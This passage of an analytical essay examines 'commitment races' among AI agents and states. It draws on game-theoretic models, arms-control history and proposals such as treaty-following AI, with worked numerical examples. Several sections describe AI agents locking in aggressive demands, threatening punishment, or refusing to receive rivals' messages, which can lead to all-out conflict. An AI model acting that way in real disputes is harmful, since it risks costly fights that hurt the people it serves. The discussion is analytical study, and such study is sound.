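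These agents also have a reason to wait, because they would choose better commitments if they first learned more about the world and one another. Kokotajlo argues that they would all benefit if everyone waited, but that each benefits from committing early. So they commit much sooner than they otherwise would, and perhaps before they are wise enough to choose well.

For example, suppose two sides dispute a surplus of 100 and one of them is considering a demand for 80. If it commits today, there is a 70% chance that its rival will concede. Otherwise they fight and get nothing, perhaps because the rival is unable to meet the demand or has just made one of its own. Committing today is therefore worth 56. A month spent studying the rival would raise the chance of success to 90% and the value of the demand to 72. But if the rival commits first during that month, the side that waited will have to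 accept 20. If the chance of this is r, waiting is worth

72(1 − r) + 20r = 72 − 52r.

This falls below 56 once r exceeds 16/52, or about 31%.

Waiting would still be better for the two sides together. When the demand succeeds, the rival keeps the remaining 20, so nothing is lost. This happens 70% of the time if the first side commits today. If it waits, the two sides avoid a fight at least 90% of the time, whichever of them makes the demand. Committing today therefore leaves the two sides with at least 20 less in total, on average, than waiting would. Even so, it can be the right choice for the first side, because much of the loss falls on the rival and waiting risks letting the rival commit first.

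The threshold depends heavily on what a side gets if its rival commits first. If it would still get 50, waiting would be worthwhile unless the chance of the rival going first were above about 73%. If it would get nothing, the threshold would fall to about 22%. Fear can also spread from one side to the other. A side that sees a 25% chance of its rival going first would prefer to wait. But if it then learns that the rival is more nervous and sees a 35% chance of being beaten to it, it should expect the rival to commit at once, so it must commit first or settle for 20.

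Kokotajlo considers the objection that an advanced AI would surely foresee such a disaster and find a better commitment. He answers that the agent may see the danger and still be under pressure to commit before it has worked out what to do. The example above supports this, since the side that commits today does so knowing that it has a 30% chance of ending up in a fight.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so they might be rare among AI systems too. Kokotajlo replies that they do happen, especially where no authority keeps order, and that an AI might be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to care about its reputation. He also expects an AI to make credible commitments more easily, but this is the weakest part of his reply, because Leskelä found serious drawbacks in every mechanism for doing so.

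Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to be persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other silly arguments for acting at once, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. The objection also assumes that the argument is silly, which is false when the rival is likely enough to go first.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) discusses a remedy for some of the damage from haste. An agent could commit early to doing whatever a wiser version of itself would have chosen. It would then avoid being bound by a demand it made only because it hadn't yet thought of a fairer way to divide the surplus. But the wiser version might still choose to ignore its rival's demand. If both agents do this, they are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous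 choices, however carefully each has thought.

### Why an agent might refuse to look

DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes how two agents, Alice and Bob, might end up in this position. They are bargaining over a resource such as computing power, a legal settlement or the instructions for a successor they will train together. Each eventually settles on a "program", a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the bargaining fails. Each program can take account of the other. For example, Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if Bob refuses.

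Before bargaining begins, each agent can commit to limits on the program it will use. It can also spend time thinking or developing better ways to commit. And it can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments.

DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has relevant private information, which removes two familiar explanations for conflict. To explain why such capable agents might still make incompatible demands, his companion piece, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, goes through the ways Bob could try to avoid a clash.

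Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own, perhaps on a server that both of them trust, and then pick a demand that fits with hers. But Alice can foresee that if Bob looks, he is probably planning to adapt to what he finds, so she has a reason to write a program that demands more if he has looked. If she can't write such a program, she could watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as he has used it.

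Suppose Bob expects Alice's program to demand 80 out of 100 if he looks, which would leave him with 20. If he commits to 60 without looking, he gets 60 if her program accepts this and nothing if it doesn't. Committing blindly is better for him as long as he thinks the chance of agreement is above one in three, so he could reasonably accept a chance of conflict of almost two in three.

Bob could instead commit blindly to a program that softens its demand if the two programs would otherwise clash, but this has the same weakness. If his program demands 60 but would drop to 30 to avoid a clash, a program that detects this can demand 70 at no risk. So Bob may prefer a program that never softens, although some rules for renegotiating after a clash avoid this particular problem.

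The remaining hope is that Alice and Bob think so alike that each can treat its own choice of a fair demand as a sign that the other will choose one too. DiGiovanni doubts that this will happen reliably. Two agents might accept the same theory of rational choice and still model the situation differently, or notice different evidence about each other. A policy of making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones would also prevent conflict if everyone adopted it, but an agent that expects most others to yield may demand more and ignore their policies.

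An agent may also stop listening temporarily. Suppose Alice has a sophisticated program in mind but can't yet commit to it credibly. Meanwhile, Bob might commit to a high demand, but only if he thought it would influence her. She can discourage him by refusing to receive his messages until she can commit, much as Schelling's bargainer gains by being unable to receive letters. DiGiovanni notes the risk that Bob may do the same.

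This account differs from the models of Crawford and of Ellingsen and Miettinen in how much the parties know. Those models are solved for an equilibrium, which DiGiovanni thinks is a poor guide to bargaining between AI systems, because each side would have to predict the other's strategy correctly despite having a reason not to learn it. Alice could learn only so much from Bob's past behaviour, since the stakes may have been lower then and he may have changed his mind about other agents. Without an equilibrium, however, there is no figure to replace the 81%. DiGiovanni gives reasons why capable agents might clash but doesn't estimate how often they would.

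He doesn't expect it to be the usual outcome. Fair demands are less risky than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them, and he thinks intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But he worries that some agents may have values or beliefs that make the gamble look worthwhile.

DiGiovanni finds the term "commitment race" useful in some contexts, but he thinks it carries associations, such as speed, that his argument doesn't need. Alice and Bob could have years to prepare and still make incompatible demands, because extra time wouldn't remove Bob's reason for not looking at Alice's program.

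## Why committing first to restraint usually wins nothing from a rival

According to premise 3, a party wins nothing from its rival by committing first to restraint, so nobody hurries to do so (premise 4). How well these premises hold depends on how the restraint affects the rival. The rival may be able to exploit it, may have to match it to benefit, or, if frightened, may call off an attack because of it.

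### Restraint that a rival can exploit

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state would rather its rival be the first to promise unconditional restraint. Going first leaves a state worse off than if neither had promised anything, so neither ever makes the promise.

Sometimes unconditional restraint is worthwhile even if the other side gives nothing in return, but both sides may still delay it. Suppose two neighbours keep armies at a shared border, and each loses 1 a year until one of them withdraws. The one that withdraws gains 2 from then on, while its neighbour gains 6 because it now faces an empty border. Each would rather withdraw and gain 2 than continue the standoff forever, but each waits in the hope of gaining 6.

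Holding out for another year costs 1. That is worthwhile only if the neighbour is likely enough to withdraw in the meantime, which would bring an extra 4. In the symmetric equilibrium these considerations balance, so each side withdraws at a rate of one in four per year, and the first withdrawal comes after two years on average. If c is the yearly cost to each side, the average wait is

(F − L)/(2c).

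The more a side gains by moving second, the longer both sides wait. If the second to move gained 10 instead of 6, the average wait would be four years.

If either side had withdrawn on the first day, the two would have gained a total of 8. Waiting two years reduces that total by 4, leaving each side with an average of 2, which it could have had by withdrawing at once.

### Restraint with a condition attached

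With a conditional order such as "our missiles stay unfuelled as long as yours do", both states get a payoff of 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma whichever announces it first, so neither has a reason to hurry.

Unlike the firm prices in Schelling's bargaining by letter, two such orders can cross without harm, because both governments can keep them. But if each government promises to drain the fuel from its missiles after the other has done so, both can keep their promises forever without draining any. They could avoid this by naming a date on which both will act.

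Not caring who goes first can also cause delay if making the offer puts the proposer at a disadvantage. A leader who proposes restraint may look weak at home, and somebody has to draft the terms. Suppose this lowers the proposer's payoff from 3 to 2, while the other side still gets 3. Each government has one chance to make the offer before talks close, and both get 1 if neither does. In the symmetric equilibrium, each makes the offer half the time, so a quarter of the time neither does.

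The United States wrote conditional restraint into law in 1985, when Congress barred weapons tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from them too, according to the Lowy Institute's October 2026 article *Golden Dome*. The next year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

### Restraint that calms a frightened rival

The case for early restraint is strongest when a rival might attack out of fear. Patell and Guest consider what the United States should do if other governments come to believe that American AI will soon give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the power to get its way indefinitely on everything that matters. They think it unclear whether such an advantage is possible. But a government that expects the United States to gain one might start a war while it still can, even at the risk of nuclear war. The United States could make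 such a war less likely by showing that it would not threaten other countries' survival.

The model has two states. State A is on course to gain an advantage, and State B decides whether to attack before A gets it. If B attacks, each side loses c. If A gets the advantage and doesn't use it, both get 0. If A uses it, B loses more than c. Only A knows whether it would want to use the advantage.

Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and B would lose 100 if A overwhelmed it. B then does better to attack if it sees more than a 10% chance of being overwhelmed. Say B sees a 40% chance that AI will give A the advantage and a 40% chance that A would then use it. The overall chance is 16%, so B attacks. If a pledge from A lowers the second estimate to 20%, the overall chance falls to 8%, and B does not attack.

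If A intends to keep its word, it now gets 0 instead of losing 10 in a war. B also does slightly better, since its expected loss falls from 10 to 8. By contrast, when Schelling's house buyer gains $3,000 by committing first, the seller loses the same amount.

If B instead goes first and irrevocably promises not to attack, A gets 0 without pledging anything, so it loses nothing by going second. But B has given up its only protection against a 16% risk, and its expected loss is 16, twice what it would be if A had pledged first. B therefore wants A to pledge first, but A is happy to let B do so.

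A may still have good reason to commit to restraint quickly, because a pledge is useless if it arrives after B has decided to attack. Premise 4 is therefore too strong. But A isn't trying to make its pledge before B makes a similar one, so there is no race.

Patell and Guest also address the objection that reassuring a rival is an undue concession. They reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, which would suffer greatly in a war with a near-equal even if it won. They note that at points in the Cold War the country arranged its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the ability to win. Their model covers only a promise by one side, and they leave open how restraint would work if several countries with powerful AI could all make such promises.

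### Making the pledge believable

How convincing the pledge must be depends on what B already believes. In the example, B held off although it still saw a 20% chance that A would use its advantage. If B were certain that A would get the advantage, a 20% chance would make it attack. Patell and Guest likewise conclude that restraint is hard to make credible when rivals are sure of American dominance, and more feasible when they have realistic doubts about both American capabilities and intentions.

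A bare promise does little, because an aggressive state would make it too. They therefore go through four kinds of costly signal, which put some expense or penalty behind the promise:

- **Sunk costs**, which A pays now whatever it does later. These fail because an aggressive A has even more reason to pay than a restrained one. By avoiding war, it also gets its chance to dominate.
- **Installment costs**, which A pays later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. These fail for a similar reason.
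- **Tying hands**, where A pays only if it breaks its word, for example through damage to its reputation.
- **Reducible costs**, where A pays up front and recovers the money if it keeps its word.

Suppose an aggressive A would gain 50 by using its advantage. If the penalty for breaking its promise is 30, it can make the promise, break it once it is strong enough, and still come out 20 ahead. If the penalty is 50 or more, it gains nothing by breaking the promise, so both kinds of A make the promise and keep it. B can then rely on the promise even though it still can't tell which kind of A it faces.

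In one variant of the model, the pledge does reveal A's intentions. An aggressive A might be so afraid of B catching up that it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. If the penalty is also large enough (at least 60 with these numbers), only a restrained A makes the pledge.

Patell and Guest think AI makes any such penalty hard to set, partly because of what they call the *power-shift problem*. The promise has to hold even after A has become far stronger. By then A might gain 500 instead of 50 by breaking it, and other countries may no longer be able to punish A. A fine that looks enormous today might look trivial after years of AI-driven growth. The promise also faces a *type-shift problem* because the officials who made it may leave office or change their minds once dominance is within reach.

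A country can back its promise with a deposit instead of its reputation. The United States, for example, could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A government able to overwhelm its rivals might be able to retake the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

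Foreclosure guarantees are meant to remove the option altogether, either by building AI that lacks the dangerous abilities or by making it refuse to use them. It is difficult to prove that no secret systems exist, and Patell and Guest point out that an AI that never designs a weapon could still do research that leads to one. It could also help build a successor without the same limits.

Two of their more speculative ideas would automate restraint:

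- **Active shields** are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The machine has to recognise an attack, and both sides have reasons to fool it. A weapon that simply shuts down outside a permitted area has an easier job, because it only needs to know where it is.
- **Automatic degradation** would damage or lock the state's own assets if it struck first, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar structure, since sanctions would return after a complaint unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could cripple a state that had kept its word.

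Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything so drastic today. But a promise might not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up may need reassurance only until it does.

The power-shift problem is a reason to start early, while other countries can still impose penalties that matter. But it can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that stricter oversight of secret weapons programmes, though meant to reassure rivals, could suggest to them that new AI-derived weapons are on the way. The pledge might then raise B's estimate of how likely A is to get the advantage by more than it lowers B's estimate of how likely A would be to use it.

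### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

States could avoid the question of who goes first by adopting restraint together. *Patell and Guest* propose writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how an AI should behave, and compare this to an idea that *Treaty-Following AI* develops in detail. A treaty-following agent generally carries out its owner's instructions but refuses any action that would breach a designated treaty. For example, if several states agreed that their agents would not break into certain national data networks or attack critical infrastructure, each state's agents would refuse an official's order to do either.

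The proposal responds to familiar weaknesses of treaties. Governments dislike intrusive monitoring because it can expose their secrets, and an AI agent might exploit loopholes with or without orders. If the agents themselves applied the treaty, its terms would constrain their actions from the start, instead of giving other states grounds to complain afterwards.

Suppose that such a treaty takes effect for two states only once both have ratified it, and that one ratifies in March and the other in September. Ratifying early doesn't leave the first state exposed, because its agents remain as free as its rival's until September. From then on, both states benefit from mutual restraint. Ratifying first is therefore worth exactly as much as ratifying second.

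The problem of who commits first can return when the states install the agents. If one state has installed them and the other only claims to have done so, the first is exposed again. A state might also keep some agents outside the treaty or alter them after inspection. Someone must also decide what the treaty means in particular cases. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having the agents apply the standard international rules for interpreting treaties, or setting up special rules and arbitration bodies. It presents the whole scheme as conditional on solving outstanding technical, legal and political problems.

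### The 1991 nuclear reductions

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts to American tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. The United States would stop deploying entire categories of them abroad. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, Bush hoped that Moscow would do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced Soviet cuts on 5 October.

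Moscow's eight-day response was extraordinarily fast for arms control. But the National Security Archive (2016), which published declassified documents on the episode, notes that Bush took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Washington's delay fits the pattern, although we can't tell from this case whether each side was simply waiting for the other. The Soviet Union was also in political upheaval by 1991, which may have changed what both governments wanted.

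Russia reciprocated only in part. All Soviet nuclear weapons reportedly ended up back on Russian soil, but the Arms Control Association reports that the United States still accuses Russia of not destroying everything it promised to. Russia objects to the American nuclear bombs still in Europe, which the 1991 pledges didn't cover. The two countries have negotiated no further cuts or transparency measures for these weapons since the early 1990s.

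### The pledge against destroying satellites

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from Earth to hit a satellite. She also called on other countries to make similar commitments, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022). Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed a satellite in such a test, creating more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023).

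Canada followed a month later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). New Zealand made the pledge in July, Germany and Japan in September, and South Korea and the United Kingdom in October. On 7 December the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on all states to do the same, with 155 votes in favour, 9 against and 9 abstentions (voting record for *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). By January 2025, 37 countries had followed the United States, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

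Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever carried out such tests. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. So the pledge spread to countries that had no tests to give up, but not to the three whose restraint would have mattered most.

The pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests could still benefit the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that the country has an unusually strong interest in limiting debris because its daily life and overseas military operations rely heavily on satellites. China's 2007 test created over 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. The United States hoped to discourage more tests like this, and it gave up little by making the pledge. It had not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, and it remains free to develop these missiles, test them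 without destroying anything, and even use them in a war.

The United States gained this benefit without taking anything from Russia or China, which kept every option they had before. If either of them had made the same pledge a month earlier, the United States would have had less debris to fear and would have lost little except some influence over the wording, so it had no reason to try to pledge first.

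Russia has led a similar effort. On 5 October 2004 it promised not to be the first to place weapons in space, and 37 countries had made that pledge by October 2025. The General Assembly took ten years to pass a resolution encouraging the pledge. The Secure World Foundation points out that the Soviet Union had already put more than a dozen weapons in orbit between 1963 and 1982, and that Russia may have tested others there since 2017. The United States did not make the pledge, and its Air Force Secretary has now said that it has weapons in orbit. *The U.S. Has Weapons in Space. Now What?* (O'Meara, 2026) describes fears that this will set off a new arms race with China and Russia. The American pledge of 2022 doesn't cover such weapons.

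The Lowy Institute article argues that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values. The American pledge isn't even binding, since Congress has never written it into law and any administration can drop it.

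## When threats do not start a race

Many threats do not cause the rush to make demands that premises 1 and 2 describe. Sometimes a party gains nothing by being first, so premise 1 is false. In other cases it would gain something, but each side has a stronger reason to ask for little or to leave things as they are.

### Promises to defend an agreed border

Suppose two states each hold 50 of a disputed 100 units of land. Either could invade and take 20 units. The other would rather lose them than fight, because a war would leave each side with the equivalent of only 20. Without commitments, a state therefore gains by invading, ending up with 70 units while its neighbour keeps 30.

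If each state automates its retaliation so that any invasion means war, an invader would get 20 instead of 70, so neither invades and both keep 50. Each state gets 50 whether it announces its promise before or after the other, so neither has a reason to announce first. Barring false alarms, both promises can stand forever without starting a war.

Each state still has a reason to act promptly, because its neighbour could invade before the promise is in place. But the neighbour could do that whether or not it had promised to defend its own land, so this isn't a race to commit first.

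The two promises are compatible because each state promises to defend 50 units, and together they claim exactly the 100 available. If each demanded 70, their claims would total 140. For the same reason, the promises work only if both states draw the border in the same place. If each has promised to defend 55, both have promised to fight over the same strip of 10, and the first patrol to enter it could start a war in which each side believes it is the defender.

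*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) describes a case of each kind. In Cold War Europe, the West conceded the east of the continent and the Soviet Union conceded the west, so each could promise to defend its half. China and India had never jointly defined their border in the Himalayas. In 1958 and 1959, both began pushing forces into mostly unoccupied mountain areas. Neither wanted a war, but they could not back down and fought one in 1962.

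The Soviet Union got its half of Europe by occupying it, in violation of what the Allies had agreed at Yalta, so the line across Europe didn't come from restraint. Deterrent threats may therefore remove the need to hurry only once a line exists. Until then, each side may rush to occupy land that it can afterwards promise to defend.

### When backing down has a price

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, where two sides fight with probability q², a commitment binds equally firmly whatever either side demands. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, drops this assumption. Two sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each side can stick to its own or accept what the other has left it. Accepting carries a penalty that grows with the amount the side gives up. If both stick, they try again in the next round, and the delay makes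 any agreement worth less to them.

How firmly a side is committed now depends on what its rival has demanded. A side that demanded 50 can back down if it can still get 40, but if it would get nothing, backing down would only bring a penalty, so it may as well hold out. As Dutta points out, an extreme demand therefore ensures that the other side stays committed.

Suppose that the surplus is 100, that each round of delay reduces its value by 10%, and that a side that backs down loses an extra 1 for every unit it gives up. The two sides expect to settle on 80 and 20, today or in any later round. The weaker side could ask for 23 instead, so that the demands overlap by 3. Its rival can then accept 77 and lose 3 for backing down, which leaves 74, or wait a round for 80, which is worth only 72 today, so it accepts. The weaker side wouldn't have given way, since taking 20 and losing 3 would leave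 it with 17, and waiting is worth 18. It therefore gets 23, and the 80–20 split can't last, because the side with the larger share has more to lose from delay.

A 60–40 split also passes this test. The side getting 40 would stick to a higher demand only if the overlap were more than 4, because otherwise backing down would be better than waiting. But its rival would give way only if the overlap were less than 3, so no demand meets both conditions.

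Dutta works out which splits survive between "familiar" bargainers, meaning those who know each other well enough to avoid an outcome when both would prefer another that they expect to be able to reach. They agree at once, and side 2's share divided by side 1's lies between

(1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂) × k₂/(1 + k₁) and (1 − δ₁)/(1 − δ₂) × (1 + k₂)/k₁.

Here k is a side's penalty for giving up one unit, and δ is the value to it today of a unit in the next round. With k = 1 and δ = 0.9 for both sides, as in the example, neither can get more than two-thirds of the surplus. If the penalty is 9 per unit instead of 1, each side gets between 47.4% and 52.6%. As the penalty rises further, the range narrows towards an even split. Firmer commitments therefore bring these two sides closer to a fair agreement, whereas in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model they push the probability of conflict towards 1.

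The even split depends on the two sides being alike. If retreat is very painful for both but twice as painful per unit for one of them, that side gets two-thirds. So governments might still compete to make retreat more painful for themselves, for instance by staking their reputation on a demand.

Strangers may also waste time by opening with extreme demands and softening them round by round, because neither side gains by softening alone. Dutta's formula for the longest possible delay gives 3 rounds in the example. If the penalty for backing down is 9 per unit, the formula gives 16 rounds, by which time the surplus would have lost more than 80% of its value.

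The whole argument requires that a side can back down by accepting some loss. If neither side can ever back down, any division of the surplus can be an equilibrium, and so can permanent deadlock. An automated ultimatum that its owner can't cancel would be an example.

### When today's bargain sets tomorrow's starting point

Many rivals bargain repeatedly over the same thing, and each settlement becomes the starting point for the next. In Pei's model, two players divide a new surplus every round. Each can stay flexible or pay a small fee to commit to a share of at least half. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they achieved. If their commitments clash, they lose that round's surplus and the starting point stays the same.

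The two never commit to less than the whole surplus when there is no precedent, either because they meet only once or because something outside their control sets each round's starting point. The reason is the same as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model.

But Pei proves that when each settlement carries over to later rounds, the players are patient and the fee is low, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every round. A player who gives up the whole surplus once can expect to get nothing in later rounds too, and committing to half prevents this for a low fee. But if a player were sure that the other would ask only for half, it would save the fee by staying flexible, and the other would then do better to take everything. So in equilibrium there must be a small risk that a player will try to take everything, which gives both players a reason to keep paying the fee.

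The risk can be very small. Suppose the fee is 1% of a round's surplus, a payoff in the next round is worth 99% of the same payoff now, and half the surplus is worth half as much as all of it. By Pei's equations, each player then commits to half about 99% of the time, stays flexible about 1% of the time and demands everything about 0.02% of the time. Two commitments to half are compatible, like two promises to defend an agreed border, so neither player gains by committing first.

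Pei's equilibria discourage a grab without requiring both players to expect ruinous fighting after one, which would be a more obvious deterrent. Even after a grab, the players waste almost none of the surplus, although one of them gets nearly all of it.

Pei shows only that such equilibria exist. The same model also has equilibria in which, once one player has everything, both demand the whole surplus in almost every round and destroy it. The model doesn't determine which pattern two real rivals would settle into. Precedent also doesn't protect a player that already has nothing, since that player's expected payoff in Pei's fair equilibria stays at zero.

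### When challenging a border is costly

Conflict can be rare even if nobody can back down and the dispute arises only once. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two states share a territory equally. Each can leave the border alone or irrevocably order its army across it to occupy a stated share of the land. If only one gives the order, the other can concede or fight. If both do, they go to war. A state that challenges the border suffers a loss, such as casualties or sanctions, minus any benefit from looking tough at home. Each state knows the size of its own loss but not the other's. A lone challenger claims the most its rival would concede, so war breaks out only when both challenge.

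In one of Baliga and Sjöström's examples, gaining the other half of the territory is worth 0.25 to a state and losing its own half costs 0.75. A war costs each side 0.5, and each has an even chance of winning and taking everything. Its expected value is therefore

½ × 0.25 − ½ × 0.75 − 0.5 = −0.75.

That is no better than conceding everything, so a lone challenger can claim the whole territory.

Suppose a state expects its rival to challenge with probability p. If the rival does challenge, the state gets −0.75 whether or not it also challenges, before counting the cost of its own challenge. If the rival doesn't, challenging gains 0.25. So the state challenges only if its cost is below 0.25(1 − p). With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, this means

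p = 0.25(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.2. Each state challenges 20% of the time, and they go to war 4% of the time.

This example meets the test for a race. Before subtracting the cost of challenging, a lone challenger gets 0.25 and the state it challenges gets −0.75, so each state would much rather lead than follow. Yet 64% of the time, neither state challenges. If neither acts, both keep what they have, and a challenge would usually cost more than it is likely to gain.

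This reassuring result depends on challenges causing large losses for the states that make them. If every possible loss were half as large, each state would challenge a third of the time and war would break out 11% of the time. Automation could have this effect if it let a state seize land without risking its soldiers.

#### Aggression from fear and from lack of fear

In the example above, the more a state expects its rival to challenge, the less willing it is to challenge. Baliga and Sjöström describe this as aggression due to a lack of fear, as in Chicken. They find this pattern when war is very damaging or when moving first brings little military advantage.

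Fear drives aggression when war does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Suppose war lowers each side's payoff by only 0.15 and a lone challenger would win 90% of the time. A state that waits while its rival challenges will concede everything and lose 0.75. If it had challenged too, neither side would have had the advantage of moving first, and it would have lost 0.4 on average. Challenging is therefore worth an extra 0.35 if the rival challenges, but only 0.25 if it doesn't. If the act of challenging itself lowers a state's payoff by 0.3, the state will leave the border alone when it trusts its rival to do the same, but will challenge once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so.

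A government that misjudges which situation it is in may choose the wrong policy. Missile defences, for example, reduce what a state would lose in a war. That discourages a rival that is aggressive because it isn't afraid, but it can provoke a frightened rival by making an attack seem more likely. Defences don't always provoke a frightened rival, because a state with better defences may also concede less, which leaves its rival with less to gain. Baliga and Sjöström note that before the First World War, people in Germany and Britain believed that attackers had the advantage, although trench warfare had given it to defenders.

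#### Why costlier wars can be more likely

When war becomes more damaging, a state has more to lose by challenging at the same time as its rival. But it can also demand more if it challenges alone, because its rival will give up more land to avoid a war. While war would still do little damage, the larger concessions outweigh the added risk, so challenges become more common as the damage increases. Once a rival would already concede everything, making war more damaging only discourages challenges.

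Baliga and Sjöström's example can be recalculated for different costs of war, still with no advantage from moving first:

| Cost of war to each side | Share of territory a lone challenger gets | Chance that each side challenges | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 14% | 2.0% |

Baliga and Sjöström think this may explain why the Cold War saw so many provocations and proxy wars. Khrushchev assisted the Cuban revolution in 1960, for instance, apparently because he was convinced the United States would back down rather than risk a major war. By the same logic, a machine that turned every clash into a much larger war could encourage challenges instead of preventing them.

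#### A second round

Baliga and Sjöström also let the two states play twice, with the first outcome setting the border for the second round. If both states care as much about the second round as the first, neither challenges in the first. A state that loses land has more to gain and less to lose from challenging later, so whoever takes land faces a more aggressive neighbour. Precedent encourages moderation in both this model and Pei's, but here it deters states from taking too much, while in Pei's it deters them from yielding too much.

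In the second and last round, each side still challenges 20% of the time. States are also less likely to show restraint in the first round if the original border is very lopsided, or if gaining land makes a state militarily stronger.

### Refusing to make a demand pay

A threat works only if its target gives in often enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has proposed a rule for responding to unfair demands. Suppose two agents can divide $10 but get nothing if they disagree. One considers $5 each to be fair, and the other demands $6. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the target accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than

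5/6 × $6 = $5,

so the other agent would have done better to ask for $5. More generally, if f is the fair share and someone demands a larger amount d, the target accepts with a probability just under f/d. It would accept a demand for $9 a little less than 56% of the time and a demand for the whole $10 a little less than half the time.

If both agents follow this rule and agree on what is fair, each gets $5 no matter which commits first. Always refusing unfair demands would have the same result, but then even the smallest disagreement about fairness would make conflict certain. An agent following Yudkowsky's rule rejects a demand for $5.10 only about 2% of the time.

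The target has to actually carry out its refusals, and it loses money by doing so too. If the demand is for $6, the target would get $4 by always accepting but only about $3.33 on average by following the rule. A "consequentialist" in Kokotajlo's sense would therefore accept every time unless it had already bound itself to the rule. Kokotajlo agrees that truly rational agents would probably handle such demands well, but he is less confident that the AI systems people actually build will.

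#### Disagreements about what is fair

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies heavily but use different standard definitions of a fair bargain. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When the systems meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

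Suppose the two systems are dividing 100 units of computing power, and the second can use at most 50. Nash's solution gives each of them 50. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If the first system uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution and the second uses Nash's, the first will consider it fair to ask for 67, but the second will see the request as bullying.

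Yudkowsky's rule would reduce this clash but not eliminate it. The second system thinks the first deserves 50, so it accepts a demand for 67 slightly less than 75% of the time. They fail to agree at least a quarter of the time, although neither was trying to take more than it thought fair.

Yudkowsky has also suggested a way to settle such disagreements. Each side starts from the outcome it considers fair and then works down a list of fallback offers. Each offer is worse than the last for the side making it and slightly worse for the other side. For instance, the side making the offers might get 100, then 98, then 96, while the other side gets 100, then 99, then 98. If the two lists meet, the sides lose a little but avoid a fight. A side gains nothing by starting with a greedier idea of fairness, because the other side's fallback offers only get worse for it.

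*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains why an AI might refuse to join a procedure that would let it and its rival avoid the worst outcome. Suppose the AI is confident that its rival will back down anyway, and doesn't expect a fight to do it much harm. If it joins, the rival may ask for more, knowing that the procedure will prevent the worst outcome. The rival could promise not to, but it would then have to prove what it would have demanded if the AI had stayed out.

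An online post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, illustrates how hard it is to find a complete solution. It originally argued that an AI could easily resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

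#### Rivals that don't adjust their demands

Even a shared idea of fairness doesn't guarantee that refusals will deter anyone. As DiGiovanni points out, a rival may have committed to a high demand without first checking the target's policy, for the same reason that the target fixed its own policy in advance. The refusal then comes too late to deter the rival and causes a conflict instead.

DiGiovanni also doubts that experience would lead all capable agents to the same policy, because the best way to bargain depends on the other party. An AI that has mostly dealt with agents that give in may learn to make larger demands than an AI that has mostly dealt with agents that refuse. An AI may also face a high-stakes dispute long before it has become very good at bargaining.

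Even a few agents that always give in can make it more profitable to demand $9 out of $10 than to ask for $5. Suppose the demander can't tell whether its target always gives in or follows Yudkowsky's rule. Demanding $9 earns $9 from a target that gives in and, on average, just under $5 from one that follows the rule.

Refusing more often would deter more demands. If the agents that resist accept a demand for $9 only half the time, the demand earns an average of $4.50 from them, and it beats a fair demand only if more than one in nine targets always give in. If the agents that resist never accept, it beats a fair demand only if more than five in nine targets always give in. But if they never accept, conflict is certain whenever someone overestimates how many targets will give in and demands $9 from an agent that resists.

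## When restraint commitments do start a race

A promise of restraint has to specify how much each side gives up, when the restraint begins and what counts as breaking it. A party that can set these terms before its rival does may set them in its own favour, and then premise 3 is false.

### An offer to cooperate part of the time

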